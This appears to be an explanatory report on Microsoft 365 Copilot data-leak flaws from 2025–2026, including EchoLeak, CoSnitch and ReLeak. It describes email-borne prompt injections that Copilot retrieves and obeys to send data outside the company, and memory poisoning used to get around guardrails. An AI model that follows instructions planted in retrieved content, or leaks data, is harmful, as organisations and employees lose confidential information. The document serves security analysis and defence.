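In June 2025, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider obtain company data by sending an email. The recipient didn't have to open it or click on anything, because Copilot could retrieve it during ordinary use and follow the instructions in it. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), Microsoft confirmed the flaw, rated it critical and fixed it, and there was no evidence of malicious use.

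Copilot's permission checks didn't stop the attack, as TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* explains. The employee was entitled to the data, so the checks didn't withhold it. Copilot failed to separate an outsider's text from the instructions it should follow, and GCVE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711*, classifies it as an injection. Neither news report mentions that the attack needed several turns.

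Bhatt and colleagues' rule might not have stopped EchoLeak either, because the outsider wasn't a participant in the employee's request. To stop it, the software would have had to check every route data could take out of the company, not just replies to named people. Labels could help with such a check.

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails marked as confidential, despite policies meant to keep such emails away from it. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, dates the discovery to 21 January. GMX reported that a notice for staff of England's National Health Service attributed the error to a "code issue". Microsoft confirmed the error in a statement quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. The company said that the emails came from users' own drafts and sent items, and that nobody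 had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see.

If so, this wasn't a leak in the sense used here. But it shows that external enforcement can fail, because the fault was in the software that should have kept the emails from the model. A deterministic check is only reliable if its code is correct. A single request was enough to trigger the error, and earlier turns apparently played no part.

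Microsoft published a notice of another flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 7 May. In June, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) described a flaw that required a single click from the victim.

CoSnitch, which the security company Varonis disclosed in August 2026, is the closest of these cases to a leak over several turns. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the attack combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's persistent memory to get around its guardrails. Such entries can affect later exchanges, so a check of the current request alone could miss the cause. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too.

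The newest case, ReLeak, became public in December 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes three attacks that again began with an email. One ordinary request from the employee made Copilot retrieve the email and send data to an outside server. The separation between data and instructions failed again, and a documented block on outgoing traffic also failed. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November. The researchers who found the flaws know of no real attacks, although Fadilpašić (2026) calls ReLeak a campaign in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*.

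Sometimes every check works but the access rights themselves are wrong. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that many employees are allowed to open far more files than anyone intended, because of old group permissions or sites shared with the whole company. Few people used to have the patience to find these files, but an assistant can find them in seconds. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, told John that it had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had access. A model or filter that enforced the given access rights perfectly would still reveal this information, because the rights allow it.

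Companies publish almost no field data on leaks over several turns. The notices and news reports about Copilot describe flaws and fixes, but don't give the share of conversations that leaked data or the turn at which the leaks happened, and Bargury reports "many cases" without giving a number. The lack of data doesn't show that such leaks are rare, because they're harder to notice than an attack that sends data to an outside server. If Mallory works out Bob's salary from two permitted averages, the company's logs will show two correct answers.
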